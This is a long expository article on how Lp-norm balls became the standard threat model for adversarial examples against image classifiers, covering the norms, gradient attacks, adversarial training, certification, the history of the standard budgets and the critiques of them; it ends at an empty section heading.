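# Lp-norm balls as the standard threat model for adversarial examples, and the case against them

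## Adversarial examples, threat models and Lp balls

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine learning model err. Most research on the subject concerns image classifiers, and most of that research assumes that the attacker starts from an ordinary image and must keep the altered image within a fixed distance of it. The permitted images form an Lp ball, which is the set of all points within a fixed distance of a centre, as measured by an Lp norm. Researchers train models against attacks inside this ball and rank models by how well they withstand them. Critics have argued since at least 2018 that these assumptions have little to do with what real attackers do.

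### What an image classifier computes

A computer represents an image as a list of numbers. A greyscale image has one brightness value for each pixel, and a colour image has three, for red, green and blue. An image classifier is a function that takes this list and returns one label from a fixed set. In the usual construction, described by Carlini and Wagner (2016) in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, a neural network computes a score for every class, then converts the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. The class with the largest number becomes the label.

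Researchers train such a function instead of writing its rules by hand. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) explains that training adjusts the network's parameters (its internal numbers) on a set of labelled images to lower a loss, a number that is high when the outputs fit the correct labels badly. Researchers then measure accuracy on test images that they kept out of training.

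Three datasets come up often. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 values per image. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs in ten classes, such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour channels, or 3,072 values. ImageNet contains larger colour photographs in 1,000 classes, and models commonly receive them at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values.

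### A narrow definition and a broad one

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that they could make a good classifier mislabel an image it had labelled correctly by altering the image so slightly that a person would typically see no difference. The narrow definition of an adversarial example, a small perturbation of a correctly classified input, comes from that finding. Serban and colleagues write it as a search for the image nearest to the original among all the images that the model labels differently from the original.

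Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, prefer to define an adversarial example broadly, as any input that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause a mistake. They take this definition from an earlier text by Ian Goodfellow and others. It does not require an original image, and if there is one, the change to it need not be small. Limiting the size of the change is one possible restriction among many.

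### The three parts of a threat model

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, treat it as a part of any defence, because without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivial to refute. (An attacker with no restrictions could simply replace the picture of a cat with a picture of a dog.)

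The attacker usually wants the model to misclassify an input. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model assigns any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat. In some applications, only one kind of error matters much. The maker of a malware detector, for example, worries about malicious programs that pass as harmless, and much less about harmless programs flagged as malicious.

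Threat models differ in how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's full design and parameters, while a black-box attacker can typically only submit inputs and see the outputs. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds a grey-box level between them and a "no-box" level at which the attacker has no direct access. White-box evaluation is the most common choice because it permits the strongest attacks. It also follows Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a defence should not depend on keeping its design secret.

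The Lp ball specifies the attacker's capability. The attacker receives an image, typically from the test set, and may replace it with any image within distance ε of it. Defining the ball requires choosing a distance metric and a value for ε.

### Four ways to measure a change

Write the change to an image as a list of differences v, one for each value. For p of 1 or more, its Lp norm is

‖v‖ₚ = (|v₁|ᵖ + |v₂|ᵖ + … + |vₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

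A larger p gives more weight to the largest differences, and in the limit, which is the L-infinity norm, only the largest one counts. L0 does not fit the formula and is not strictly a norm, but researchers group it with the others.

An example image has four grey pixels, with brightness on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). An attacker raises the first pixel by 0.1, lowers the second by 0.2, leaves the third unchanged and raises the fourth by 0.2.

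| Norm | What it measures | Value for this change |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | How many values changed | 3 |
| L1 | Sum of the absolute changes | 0.1 + 0.2 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.5 |
| L2 | Euclidean length | √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0 + 0.04) = 0.3 |
| L-infinity | Largest single change | 0.2 |

For colour images, L0 can count either altered pixels or altered colour values. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, so a pixel with one altered colour value counts the same as a pixel with three. L-infinity and L2 account for most of the literature, but work on L0 continues. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tests attacks that may alter 5 to 20 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, or 20 to 100 pixels of an ImageNet image.

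### The ball, the budget and the pixel scale

The Lp ball around an image x is the set of all images x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ₚ ≤ ε, where the radius ε is the attacker's budget. Under an L-infinity budget, every pixel value may change by up to ε at the same time, and leaving some unchanged does not allow larger changes to others. An L2 budget is shared across the whole image, so a larger change to one part leaves less room to change the rest.

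Budgets are easy to misread because two scales are in use. Image files normally store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, but many researchers rescale the values to between 0 and 1. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses both scales, with an L-infinity budget of 0.3 for MNIST and 8 for CIFAR-10. The 8 means 8 steps out of 255, or about 0.031 on the 0-to-1 scale, so the MNIST budget is nearly ten times as large. Writing the CIFAR-10 budget as 8/255 avoids the confusion. Software can also avoid it by putting all values on the same scale. *Foolbox* (2017), a toolbox for running attacks, divides every value by the width of the permitted range before measuring a distance.

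### The attacker's problem and robust accuracy

Inside the ball, the attacker wants a change that makes the model wrong. Whether the model is right or wrong is an awkward thing to optimise, because the answer stays the same over long stretches and then flips. Researchers therefore let the attacker push up the loss, which varies smoothly enough to follow:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε,

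where θ stands for the model's parameters and y for the correct label.

The standard method, projected gradient descent, works in small steps. A white-box attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows whether raising or lowering each value would increase the loss. The attacker moves every value a little in that direction, pulls any value that has left the ball back to its edge, and repeats. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained against attacks of 7 steps of size 2 within a ball of radius 8. The fast gradient sign method needs less computation because it takes only one large step.

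Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly under the worst change in the ball. An image that the model gets wrong before any attack counts as a failure, so robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary ("clean") accuracy. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, note that nobody can compute the exact figure for networks in general. Researchers instead report accuracy under the worst change they found, which is an upper bound because a better attack can only lower it. For example, the same MNIST network from Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 95.6% against the one-step attack, 93.2% against 40 steps of projected gradient descent, and 89.3% against 100 steps with 20 random restarts.

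To make results comparable, Croce and colleagues evaluate submitted models with AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks, each applied only to the images that survived the previous ones. They took their budgets from earlier literature. For CIFAR-10 these are 0.5 in L2 and 8/255 in L-infinity, which means that no pixel value may change by more than 8 of its 255 steps. For ImageNet the L-infinity budget is 4/255. On the RobustBench leaderboard, an undefended CIFAR-10 model has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.00% in both the L-infinity and L2 balls. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examines the 98 defended models that the leaderboard lists for the 8/255 budget. The most robust of them has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%.

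### Adversarial training and certification

Nearly all of that progress comes from adversarial training. During training, the researcher attacks the current version of the model, gives it the attacked images with their correct labels, adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on them, and starts again. Mądry and colleagues write this as a problem with two layers:

choose θ to minimise the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ in the ball of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

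The inner layer is the attacker's problem, and the outer layer is ordinary training on the attacker's results. Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of their larger CIFAR-10 network from 95.2% to 87.3%, but the network reached 45.8% accuracy under their strongest attack of this kind. The choice of ball also affects training, since the model trains only on changes inside the ball. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, warn that such a model can remain vulnerable to attacks that were not used in training.

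All these figures are empirical, because they record only that known attacks failed, and a better attack might succeed. Certified robustness is a proof that the prediction is constant throughout a ball. One such proof uses the winning class's lead over each rival and a limit on how fast that lead can shrink. If the lead is 2 and provably shrinks by at most 4 per unit of distance, then no change shorter than 2/4 = 0.5 can overturn the label, whatever method the attacker uses. Weng and colleagues prove the general form of this bound. The limit on the rate, 4 in this example, is hard to find, and their practical score only estimates it, so the score is not a certificate.

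Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a verifier, a program that searches for such proofs, finds one. It cannot exceed accuracy under attack, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out, because no attack can succeed on an image that has a valid proof. True robust accuracy lies between the two, and certified accuracy often understates it considerably, especially for models that were not trained for certification.

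### Why the choice of norm matters

On CIFAR-10, an L2 ball and an L-infinity ball are quite different sets, although both can be described as "small changes".

An attacker who uses the full L-infinity budget on all 3,072 values moves each one by 8/255. The L2 length of that change is √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.74, which is roughly three and a half times the standard L2 budget of 0.5. If the attacker instead uses the whole L2 budget on a single value, that value can move by 0.5, which is half its range and about sixteen times what the L-infinity budget permits. If the attacker spreads the same L2 budget evenly over the image, each value moves by only about 2.3/255.

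Neither ball contains the other. The L-infinity ball allows a faint pattern over the whole picture, while the L2 ball allows a stronger mark in a small area. An attacker who wants to move values by the full 8 steps and stay inside both balls can alter at most 254 values, about a twelfth of the image. Bunzel calls the L2 budget of 0.5 the weaker threat, which here means that it is easier to defend against on average. Defended models have a mean robust accuracy of 76.36% against it and 53.44% against L-infinity, though the two means come from different sets of models. Even a perfect defence in the L-infinity ball would guarantee robustness to all L2 changes only up to a length of 0.031.

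For this reason, a claim of robustness means little unless it specifies a norm and a budget. Carlini and colleagues expect attackers to keep to the same norm and budget. If a defence is claimed to resist L2 changes of up to 1.5, an adversarial example outside that L2 ball may be interesting for being small in L-infinity, but it does not refute the claim.

### What the rule takes for granted

This arithmetic doesn't show that the ball is the right set to defend. At a minimum, every image in the ball must have the same true label as the image at its centre, meaning the label that careful human judges would give. Croce and colleagues say that the budgets in use were meant to ensure this. If an image in the ball has a different true label, a model that gives it the centre image's label is wrong, but robust accuracy counts that prediction as correct.

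Using an Lp ball as the threat model also means assuming that distance between pixel values matches what people notice. Mądry and colleagues wanted their set of permitted changes to capture perceptual similarity, and left better notions of it to future research. Carlini and Wagner stated outright that no distance metric measures human perception perfectly.

The remaining assumption, that robustness inside the ball matters for security, is the most sharply disputed. Gilmer and colleagues, including Ian Goodfellow, concluded in 2018 that papers on defences had mostly studied "abstract, toy games" with no link to a specific security concern. A year later, Carlini and colleagues, again including Goodfellow, conceded that the rule "does not perfectly match real-world threats" but still recommended working on it.

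## How the Lp ball became the default

Security researchers used the distance between an original input and its altered version to represent an attacker's effort, while neural network researchers used it to make sure that an altered image still showed the same thing. Research on image classification adopted the second use. Between 2013 and 2017, it grew from a way of measuring one attack into the standard most of the field used to train and score its models.

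### Distance as the attacker's effort

Spam filters and malware detectors had to deal with deliberate evasion well before anyone worried about photographs. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, a paper they first published in 2013, considered an attacker who holds a malicious file and wants a detector to pass it as legitimate. The detector computes a score g(x), which is high for files that look malicious. The attacker's problem is to

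minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max,

where x⁰ is the original file and d is some measure of distance. Apart from the choice of d, this is the problem that image researchers would later set their attackers. Biggio and colleagues wrote that the right distance depends on the application and should reflect the attacker's effort or cost. A spammer, for example, can change only so many words before the message stops making sense.

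In their main experiment, they described each PDF file by how often it contained each of about 100 structural keywords. Removing an object from a PDF tends to corrupt the file, while adding one is easy, so they allowed the counts only to rise. The L1 distance between the original and the altered file therefore had a concrete meaning, the number of keywords the attacker added. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to get past a linear classifier. They plotted the share of malicious files that each detector missed for budgets from 0 to 50, so that a designer could see how quickly it failed.

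The same paper includes a small MNIST demonstration, again with an L1 limit. In one version, the attack made a handwritten 3 more like typical 7s, and the result looked like a mixture of the two digits. The set-up didn't require the image to remain recognizable to a person as a 3. This omission is harmless for malware, because a malicious program stays malicious however odd its keyword counts look, but it matters a great deal for images.

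*Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of ten years of adversarial machine learning, treats distance limits on malware and on images as instances of one framework. But Gilmer and colleagues observe that the literature on defending image classifiers developed mostly without close ties to the earlier security research. Researchers working on images did not take up the question of how much effort a change of a given size requires from an attacker.

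### L2 and the nearest misclassified image

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) wrote *Intriguing properties of neural networks* to find out what neural networks learn, not to secure a product. They presented adversarial examples as one of two counter-intuitive properties. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, the written version of a lecture, Goodfellow (2018) recalls coining the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write that paper. He dates this to late 2013, after the work on PDF files had come out.

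Szegedy and colleagues set no budget. For each image they looked for the nearest image, in L2 distance, that the network would assign to a chosen wrong class. Carlini and Wagner describe how the search worked. Solving the problem exactly is very hard, so the attack minimised a sum instead:

c × (squared L2 distance from the original) + (loss for the wrong class).

Increasing c keeps the image closer to the original but makes the wrong label harder to reach. The attack searched over values of c for the closest image that the network still misclassified.

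They cared about small distances because tiny changes to an image do not normally change its class, so a good classifier should give stable answers for nearby images. This reasoning applies to small changes of any kind and does not favor L2 over other norms, although squared L2 distance is smooth, which suits gradient-based search.

### L-infinity and the precision of a pixel

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) did argue for a particular norm in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Digital images often store each value in 8 bits, which discards anything finer than 1/255 of the range. A classifier has no good reason to respond to a difference that the camera or file format would have discarded, so the class should stay the same if every value in the image changes by less than 1/255 of the range. This condition limits the L-infinity norm of the change.

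Taken literally, the argument from precision supports only a very small ball. The best-known example in the paper fits this limit, since the change to an ImageNet photograph corresponds to the smallest bit of an 8-bit file. For MNIST, though, Goodfellow and colleagues used a budget of 0.25, or about 64 steps out of 255, and justified it by what people can recognise rather than what a file can store. They noted that MNIST pixels roughly record "ink" or "no ink" and that people can read the altered digits without difficulty. Later budgets such as 8/255 are also too large for the argument from precision.

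### Why many tiny changes add up

The 2014 paper also explained why such faint changes have such large effects. The explanation starts with a linear classifier, which multiplies every value in the image by a weight and adds up the results:

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

If the attacker adds a change δ to the image, the score shifts by w·δ. Under an L-infinity budget of ε, the change to value i can contribute at most ε|wᵢ|. The attacker achieves this by raising the value where the weight is positive and lowering it where the weight is negative. Since the budget applies to every value separately, the attacker can do this everywhere at once:

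largest shift = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁, reached at δ = ε·sign(w).

Suppose the image has 3,072 values, as in CIFAR-10, every weight has size 0.1, and ε is 8/255. If each value changes by ε with the same sign as its weight, it contributes about 0.0031, and together the values shift the score by about 9.6. If the attacker picks the signs at random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift (one standard deviation) is only 0.0031 × √3,072, or about 0.17. The two changes have the same L-infinity norm, but the aligned one shifts the score about 55 times as far.

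This gap widens as images grow. With the same weights and the same ε, the largest shift is about 2.5 for an image with 784 values and about 470 for one with 150,528. A real model might use smaller weights for larger images, which would change these figures but not the ratio between the aligned change and the random one. For weights of equal magnitude, that ratio is √n, so it rises from 28 for an MNIST digit to 388 for an ImageNet photograph.

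Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The model misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images and 99% of altered ones. The researchers proposed that common neural networks, though not linear, behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. If so, an attacker can use the gradient of the loss in place of the weights. This gives the single step of the fast gradient sign method, δ = ε·sign(gradient). The method produced an error rate of 89.4% on one MNIST network. Training on such examples reduced the rate to 17.9%, while training on images with ±ε added at random to each pixel left it at 86.2%. This difference would be expected if random changes mostly cancel.

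The linear account is only an approximation. Mądry and colleagues later found that the most damaging changes align less with the gradient as the permitted size grows. The account explains why an L-infinity ball is hard to defend, but it is unrelated to human vision and does not show that the ball is the right set to defend.

### L0 and three attacks side by side

L0, which counts altered pixels, entered the neural network literature mainly through Nicolas Papernot and colleagues. According to Carlini and Wagner, Papernot's group argued for this measure, built an attack that used it, and made it the main distance in their claims for a defence called defensive distillation. This defence trains a second network on the class probabilities that a first network produces, and had reportedly cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

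Carlini and Wagner answered with three new attacks, for L0, L2 and L-infinity, and all three succeeded against distilled networks on every image tested. They chose these norms because most earlier papers had used one of them and because Papernot and colleagues had claimed security under two. This was the right choice for refuting those claims, but it was not an independent endorsement of the norms. They relied on previous work for the idea that Lp norms reasonably approximate human perception, and they did not judge which norm was best.

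One of their results did meet the 2014 standard of precision. They could make a leading ImageNet classifier mislabel images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

Shared software spread the convention further. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) documents a collection of ready-made attacks, including the fast gradient sign method, which a researcher could run by choosing a single number, ε. The documentation says that larger values of ε fool the model more often but make the change to the input easier for a person to notice.

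### The ball becomes a training objective

Mądry and colleagues only briefly justified using the L-infinity ball. They wanted to capture perceptual similarity, and they cited the 2014 paper in calling the ball a natural choice that others had recently studied. Their contribution was the two-layer training problem, known as the min-max formulation, though they note that similar formulations go back to the statistician Abraham Wald. This formulation works for any set of permitted changes, but researchers have to specify the set before training.

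The formulation gave defenders a definite goal, which was to make the loss low everywhere in the set. If they achieve it, no permitted attack can succeed, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker's half of the problem was intractable, which would have made the formulation of little practical use. To test this assumption, Mądry and colleagues started projected gradient descent from 100,000 random points in the ball around each of several images. The searches ended in many different places, but the final losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. The team conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better.

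They then released their networks and invited others to break them. Goodfellow reported that by mid-2018, after months of public scrutiny, researchers regarded the MNIST network as highly robust, and that the leading defence descended from the same method. But the network was robust only inside the L-infinity ball, and attackers could break it by switching to an L1 ball.

### What made the ball convenient

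Showing that a model misclassified an altered image requires knowing the image's correct label. Paying people to label every attacked image would be slow and expensive, especially in adversarial training, where each pass through MNIST's 60,000 training images produces 60,000 new ones. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues described a shortcut in which each altered image takes the label of the nearby original.

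Goodfellow later presented this shortcut, which he calls label propagation, as the main purpose of the ball. Researchers would ideally test a classifier on every possible image, but they can't label them all, so they test it on those whose labels they can infer. He therefore thinks the budget should be as large as possible without changing the image's true class, and he considers it a common misconception that the changes should be imperceptible.

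If the attacker has to go unnoticed, the ball should stop where people begin to see a difference, but a ball used to supply labels can extend well past that point, up to where some image in it would change class. Papers that use both arguments leave it unclear which one a given ε is meant to satisfy.

If an attack's change falls outside the ball, bringing it back also takes little computation, because each common norm has a simple method for finding the nearest permitted change. The four-pixel change from the previous section, (0.1, −0.2, 0, 0.2), can serve as an example.

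| Budget | How to project | Result |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 0.1 | Cut every entry off at ±0.1 | (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0.1) |
| L2, 0.1 | Divide all entries by 3, because the length is 0.3 | (0.033, −0.067, 0, 0.067) |
| L1, 0.2 | Shrink every entry by 0.1, stopping at zero | (0, −0.1, 0, 0.1) |

The L1 case takes slightly more work because the amount to subtract depends on the whole change, but a one-dimensional search finds it. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) compared projecting attacks onto a restricted L1 ball during the attack search with trimming them to fit only at the end. Projecting during the search preserved up to 88 percentage points more of the attacks' success. No comparable formula exists for finding the nearest image that a person would still call a cat.

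Norms also help defenders prove robustness. In the linear example, if the score is more than 9.6 above the point where the label flips, no change within the L-infinity ball can flip the label, so the prediction is certified. For any Lp ball, the largest possible shift in the score is the ball's radius times the dual norm of the weights. The dual of the L-infinity norm is the L1 norm. The L2 norm is its own dual, so an L2 ball of radius 0.5 would allow a shift of about 2.8 in the same example. For an L1 ball, the dual norm is the largest absolute weight, because the attacker does best by putting the whole perturbation on the input with that weight.

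A deep network's gradient changes from one image to the next, so a proof of robustness needs a limit on how fast the network's output can change anywhere in the ball. A bound on the dual norm of the gradient throughout the ball provides that limit. Such a proof applies to only one type of ball, and Goodfellow noted in 2018 that this was true of every certified defence at the time.

A fixed norm and budget also let researchers compare results across papers, which makes leaderboards such as RobustBench possible. Fixed rules can also help researchers catch mistakes. An attacker with a larger budget can do everything that one with a smaller budget can, so accuracy should never rise with the budget. Gilmer and colleagues call it "hardness inversion" when a paper reports better results against a strictly stronger attacker, which usually means that the attack's search got stuck. They count 18 proposed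 defences that later researchers showed to be weaker than first reported. Those claims would have been harder to refute under vaguer rules.

### The case against L2

If the ball is meant to propagate labels, a good norm should measure harmless changes as small and class-changing ones as large. Goodfellow compared the four norms on this basis. He searched MNIST for the closest pairs of images of different digits, leaving out the 1s because many look like 7s. He then added strong random noise to a 4, which was still readable as a 4.

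| Comparison | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 7, the closest pair in L0 | 63 | 35.0 | 4.86 | 1.0 |
| 7 and 9, the closest pair in L1 | 91 | 19.9 | 3.21 | 0.996 |
| 4 and 9, the closest pair in L2 | 110 | 21.7 | 2.83 | 1.0 |
| 4 and 9, the closest pair in L-infinity | 121 | 34.0 | 3.82 | 0.76 |
| 4 and the same 4 with random noise | 784 | 116.0 | 4.8 | 0.3 |

In L2, the noisy 4 is 4.8 away from the clean one, while a 4 and a 9 can be as close as 2.83. An L2 ball large enough to include the noisy 4 could therefore also include a different digit. In L0 and L1, the noisy 4 is further from the clean one than the digits in any of the four pairs are from each other. Only L-infinity puts the noisy 4 closer than a different digit, at 0.3 compared with at least 0.76. Goodfellow's explanation is that changing one digit into another means drawing or erasing ink, which requires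 large changes to particular pixels. An L-infinity limit rules out these changes, while an L2 limit lets the attacker concentrate all of the allowed change on a few strokes.

In their 2013 demonstration, Biggio and colleagues let their attack change an image by up to 5,000 grey levels in total, or 19.6 on the 0-to-1 scale. That is almost exactly the L1 distance between the closest 7 and 9 in the table.

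The comparison is narrow. L-infinity works best for noise that changes every pixel slightly, and Goodfellow concedes that L0 and L1 do better in other examples. He mainly wanted to discourage L2. MNIST also favours L-infinity because its images are nearly black and white, so turning one digit into another means changing at least some pixels by close to their full range. Colour photographs, which the table does not cover, contain many meaningful edges with much lower contrast. Goodfellow limited the recommendation to visual object recognition. For malware, he suggested studying changes to a program that preserve what it does, which is close to the approach the security researchers had started with.

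### How papers justified the choice

Few of the papers that adopted the norms discussed any of this. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 of them, each with more than 100 citations, measured attacks with pixel norms. About 20% of the 27 assumed without evidence that the norms matched human perception, and about half used them because other papers had. The rest gave no justification.

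By this count, none of the 27 papers offered evidence that the norms fit what people see. But the survey had no category for papers that defend a norm on other grounds, such as the precision of pixels or the need for labels, so it may be unfair to a few of the original papers. It is more informative about the later papers, which most often justified their choice of norm by citing an earlier paper.

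A year earlier, Gilmer and colleagues had found the same rules in well over fifty papers on defences: the attacker starts with an image from the data and changes it within an Lp budget. Many of the papers never stated these rules, so Gilmer and colleagues inferred them from how each defence was tested. They then compared the rules with a list of constraints that real attackers might face. The closest match was a requirement that nobody could tell the altered image from the original. They blamed the imperfect fit on the weak motivation for the rules.

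The two surveys cover different samples that overlap to an unknown extent, so their counts can't be added. Both report that by 2018 most researchers took the rule as given. Researchers also had a practical reason to do so, because a defence tested under another rule could have been compared with few published results.

### The convention in 2026

The 2026 papers cited earlier on leaderboard models, sparse attacks and certification all still use Lp balls. They do so by design, so they cannot show what share of all research on adversarial examples does the same.

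Shirian and colleagues write that researchers typically evaluate robustness within a norm-bounded set and that most work has concentrated on L-infinity and L2. They acknowledge that closeness in an Lp norm is not the same as perceptual similarity and that critics have questioned the norms as a model of security. But they say the convention allows reproducible comparisons between attacks and between models.

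Their own proposal adds to the L1 ball a limit on how far any single value may move. On CIFAR-10 they use an L1 budget of 4, which an attacker could use up by moving four values across their whole range. If no value may move by more than 32/255, the attacker must change at least 32 values to use the full budget. For each of 18 combinations of attack, standard model and dataset, they picked the tightest limit that preserved at least 95% of the attack's original success. None of these limits was above 32/255, and the median attack kept 97% of its success. The limit on single values is an L-infinity budget, so the refined threat model consists of the images that lie in both an L1 ball and an L-infinity ball.

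## How the standard budgets were set

An Lp ball needs a radius as well as a norm. For L-infinity, researchers settled on 0.3 for MNIST, 8/255 for CIFAR-10, and first 16/255 and later 4/255 for ImageNet. For L2, they settled on 0.5 for CIFAR-10. Only 16/255 came with a clear reason for its size, given in one sentence.

### From 0.25 to 0.3 on MNIST

Goodfellow and colleagues justified their 2014 MNIST budget of 0.25 by noting that nearly every pixel is either ink or no ink. They therefore expected a classifier to handle changes "within a range of width 0.5", which is the range of a pixel that can move by 0.25 in either direction.

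Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 0.3 in 2017 and gave no reason for it. They may not have been the first to use it, but their published networks helped make it standard. Croce and colleagues note that testing new attacks on those networks became common practice.

Mądry and colleagues explained why a budget above 0.5 makes no sense. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any image into the same uniform grey. The classifier has to give that grey image a single label, which is correct for only about a tenth of MNIST's digits. Uri Shaham and colleagues had earlier reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, but true robust accuracy at that budget cannot be that high. They had tested only with a one-step attack, which failed to find the grey image.

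### Why MNIST tolerates 0.3

A budget of 0.3 lets the attacker change every pixel by almost a third of its range. On MNIST, a defender can undo most of this by rounding each pixel to 0 or 1, which restores any pixel that started out fully black or fully white if it changed by less than 0.5.

The table shows four pixels. The attacker raises the dark ones and lowers the bright one by the full 0.3.

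| Pixel | Original value | After the attack | Original, rounded | Attacked, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Faint smudge | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle of a stroke | 0.95 | 0.65 | 1 | 1 |
| Edge of a stroke | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0 | 1 |

Only the grey pixel at the edge of the stroke flips. With a budget of ε, rounding protects pixels below 0.5 − ε and above 0.5 + ε. At a budget of 0.3, the attacker can flip only pixels between 0.2 and 0.8, and MNIST has few of those. At 0.45, the attacker can flip pixels between 0.05 and 0.95, so the smudge would flip too.

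Mądry and colleagues found that their robust networks had learned something similar in training. The first layer had 32 filters (small pattern detectors), but the trained network used only three, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter computes max(0, αx − β) for a pixel value x, so it outputs zero until the pixel is bright enough. If α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, an attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise a black pixel only to 0.3, and the filter still outputs zero.

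The rounding argument explains why a robust MNIST classifier is possible at 0.3, but thresholds are not a complete defence. Mądry and colleagues built these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, and projected gradient descent fooled it on every test image.

The argument also doesn't justify stopping the budget at 0.3, since fully black and white pixels can still be told apart after any change below 0.5. Part of the reason may be that the balls around images of different digits overlap at larger budgets. In Goodfellow's comparison of MNIST digits, the closest 4 and 9 were 0.76 apart in L-infinity. The image halfway between them is 0.38 from each, so it lies in both balls at a budget of 0.38 or more, but in neither at 0.3. No classifier can be right throughout both balls when they overlap, because it would have to label the same image both a 4 and a 9.

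Training also becomes difficult at about this point. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that retraining the MNIST defence at ten budgets from 0.1 to 1.0 failed above 0.3. The paper calls this understandable because the distortion is clearly visible at such budgets, but visibility to people does not stop a network from learning, and the distortion is also visible at 0.3. Above 0.5, failure is inevitable because an attacker can turn any image uniformly grey. At 0.4, the training procedure seems to be at least partly responsible. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) found that ordinary adversarial training stopped making progress above about 0.35, and proposed starting from a network already trained at a smaller budget and training it for five more passes through the data at the larger one.

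If a defender rounded every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image to 0 or 1, only eight colours would remain and much of what distinguishes a cat from a dog would disappear, so this defence does not transfer to colour photographs. A smaller budget for CIFAR-10 therefore makes sense, although Mądry and colleagues did not make this argument.

### 16/255 on ImageNet

The one budget with a clear justification comes from *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), which tested whether adversarial images still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed with a phone. To decide how strong the changes should be, Kurakin et al. first attacked all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with several methods, at budgets from 2 to 128 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

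The one-step attack roughly halved the classifier's accuracy even at the smallest budgets. Accuracy stayed about level up to a budget of 32 and fell to almost zero by 128. This last fall is weak evidence about the classifier, because at that budget the noise had made the pictures unrecognisable to people as well. Attacks that took many small steps did more damage with finer changes, and one of them made the classifier mislabel most images at fairly small budgets.

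Kurakin and colleagues then limited all further experiments to a budget of 16. They wrote that people see such changes only as slight noise, if at all, and that attacks within this limit already cause many errors. They offered no measurements of what viewers notice. The error rate is a sensible consideration for a paper demonstrating an attack, since a budget at which attacks rarely worked would have left few successful attacks to photograph. But it doesn't show how large a change a defence should withstand.

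The same three researchers helped to organise a public contest the following year, which Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) describe in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*. Teams submitted attacks and defences as programs, and the organisers ran them against each other on 5,000 secret ImageNet-style images. For each batch of 100 images, the software drew an L-infinity budget at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 out of 255. The organisers do not explain these values in the paper, though the largest matches the earlier cap. *CAAD 2018* (2018), on a similar contest, describes limits between 4 and 16 as a way to keep the distortions imperceptible.

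A defence's official score in the contest was its accuracy over all images and all attacks, which combined easy batches at 4/255 with hard ones at 16/255 and didn't favour any one budget. Some entrants adapted to the budget they received. The team that won the targeted attack track, for example, computed its attacks on one set of models for budgets below 8/255 and another for larger ones.

The official scores also mixed weak attacks with strong ones. The winning defence had an average accuracy of 95.3%, but only 11.8% against the attack that worked best against it. The defence that did best by that second measure reached 53.6% but came 24th in the official ranking.

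### 4/255 on ImageNet

Researchers later moved to a much smaller ImageNet budget. The RobustBench leaderboard uses 4/255, the lowest of the four values in the contest. Croce and colleagues do not say which paper introduced it.

The criterion that the true label should stay the same throughout the ball doesn't explain why a budget of 4 should replace one of 16. If changes of up to 16 look like slight noise, as Kurakin and colleagues wrote in 2016, then they don't change the true label either, and the criterion would allow the larger budget. Researchers must have had another reason to prefer 4, or they no longer trusted the earlier description.

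### 8/255 and L2 0.5 on CIFAR-10

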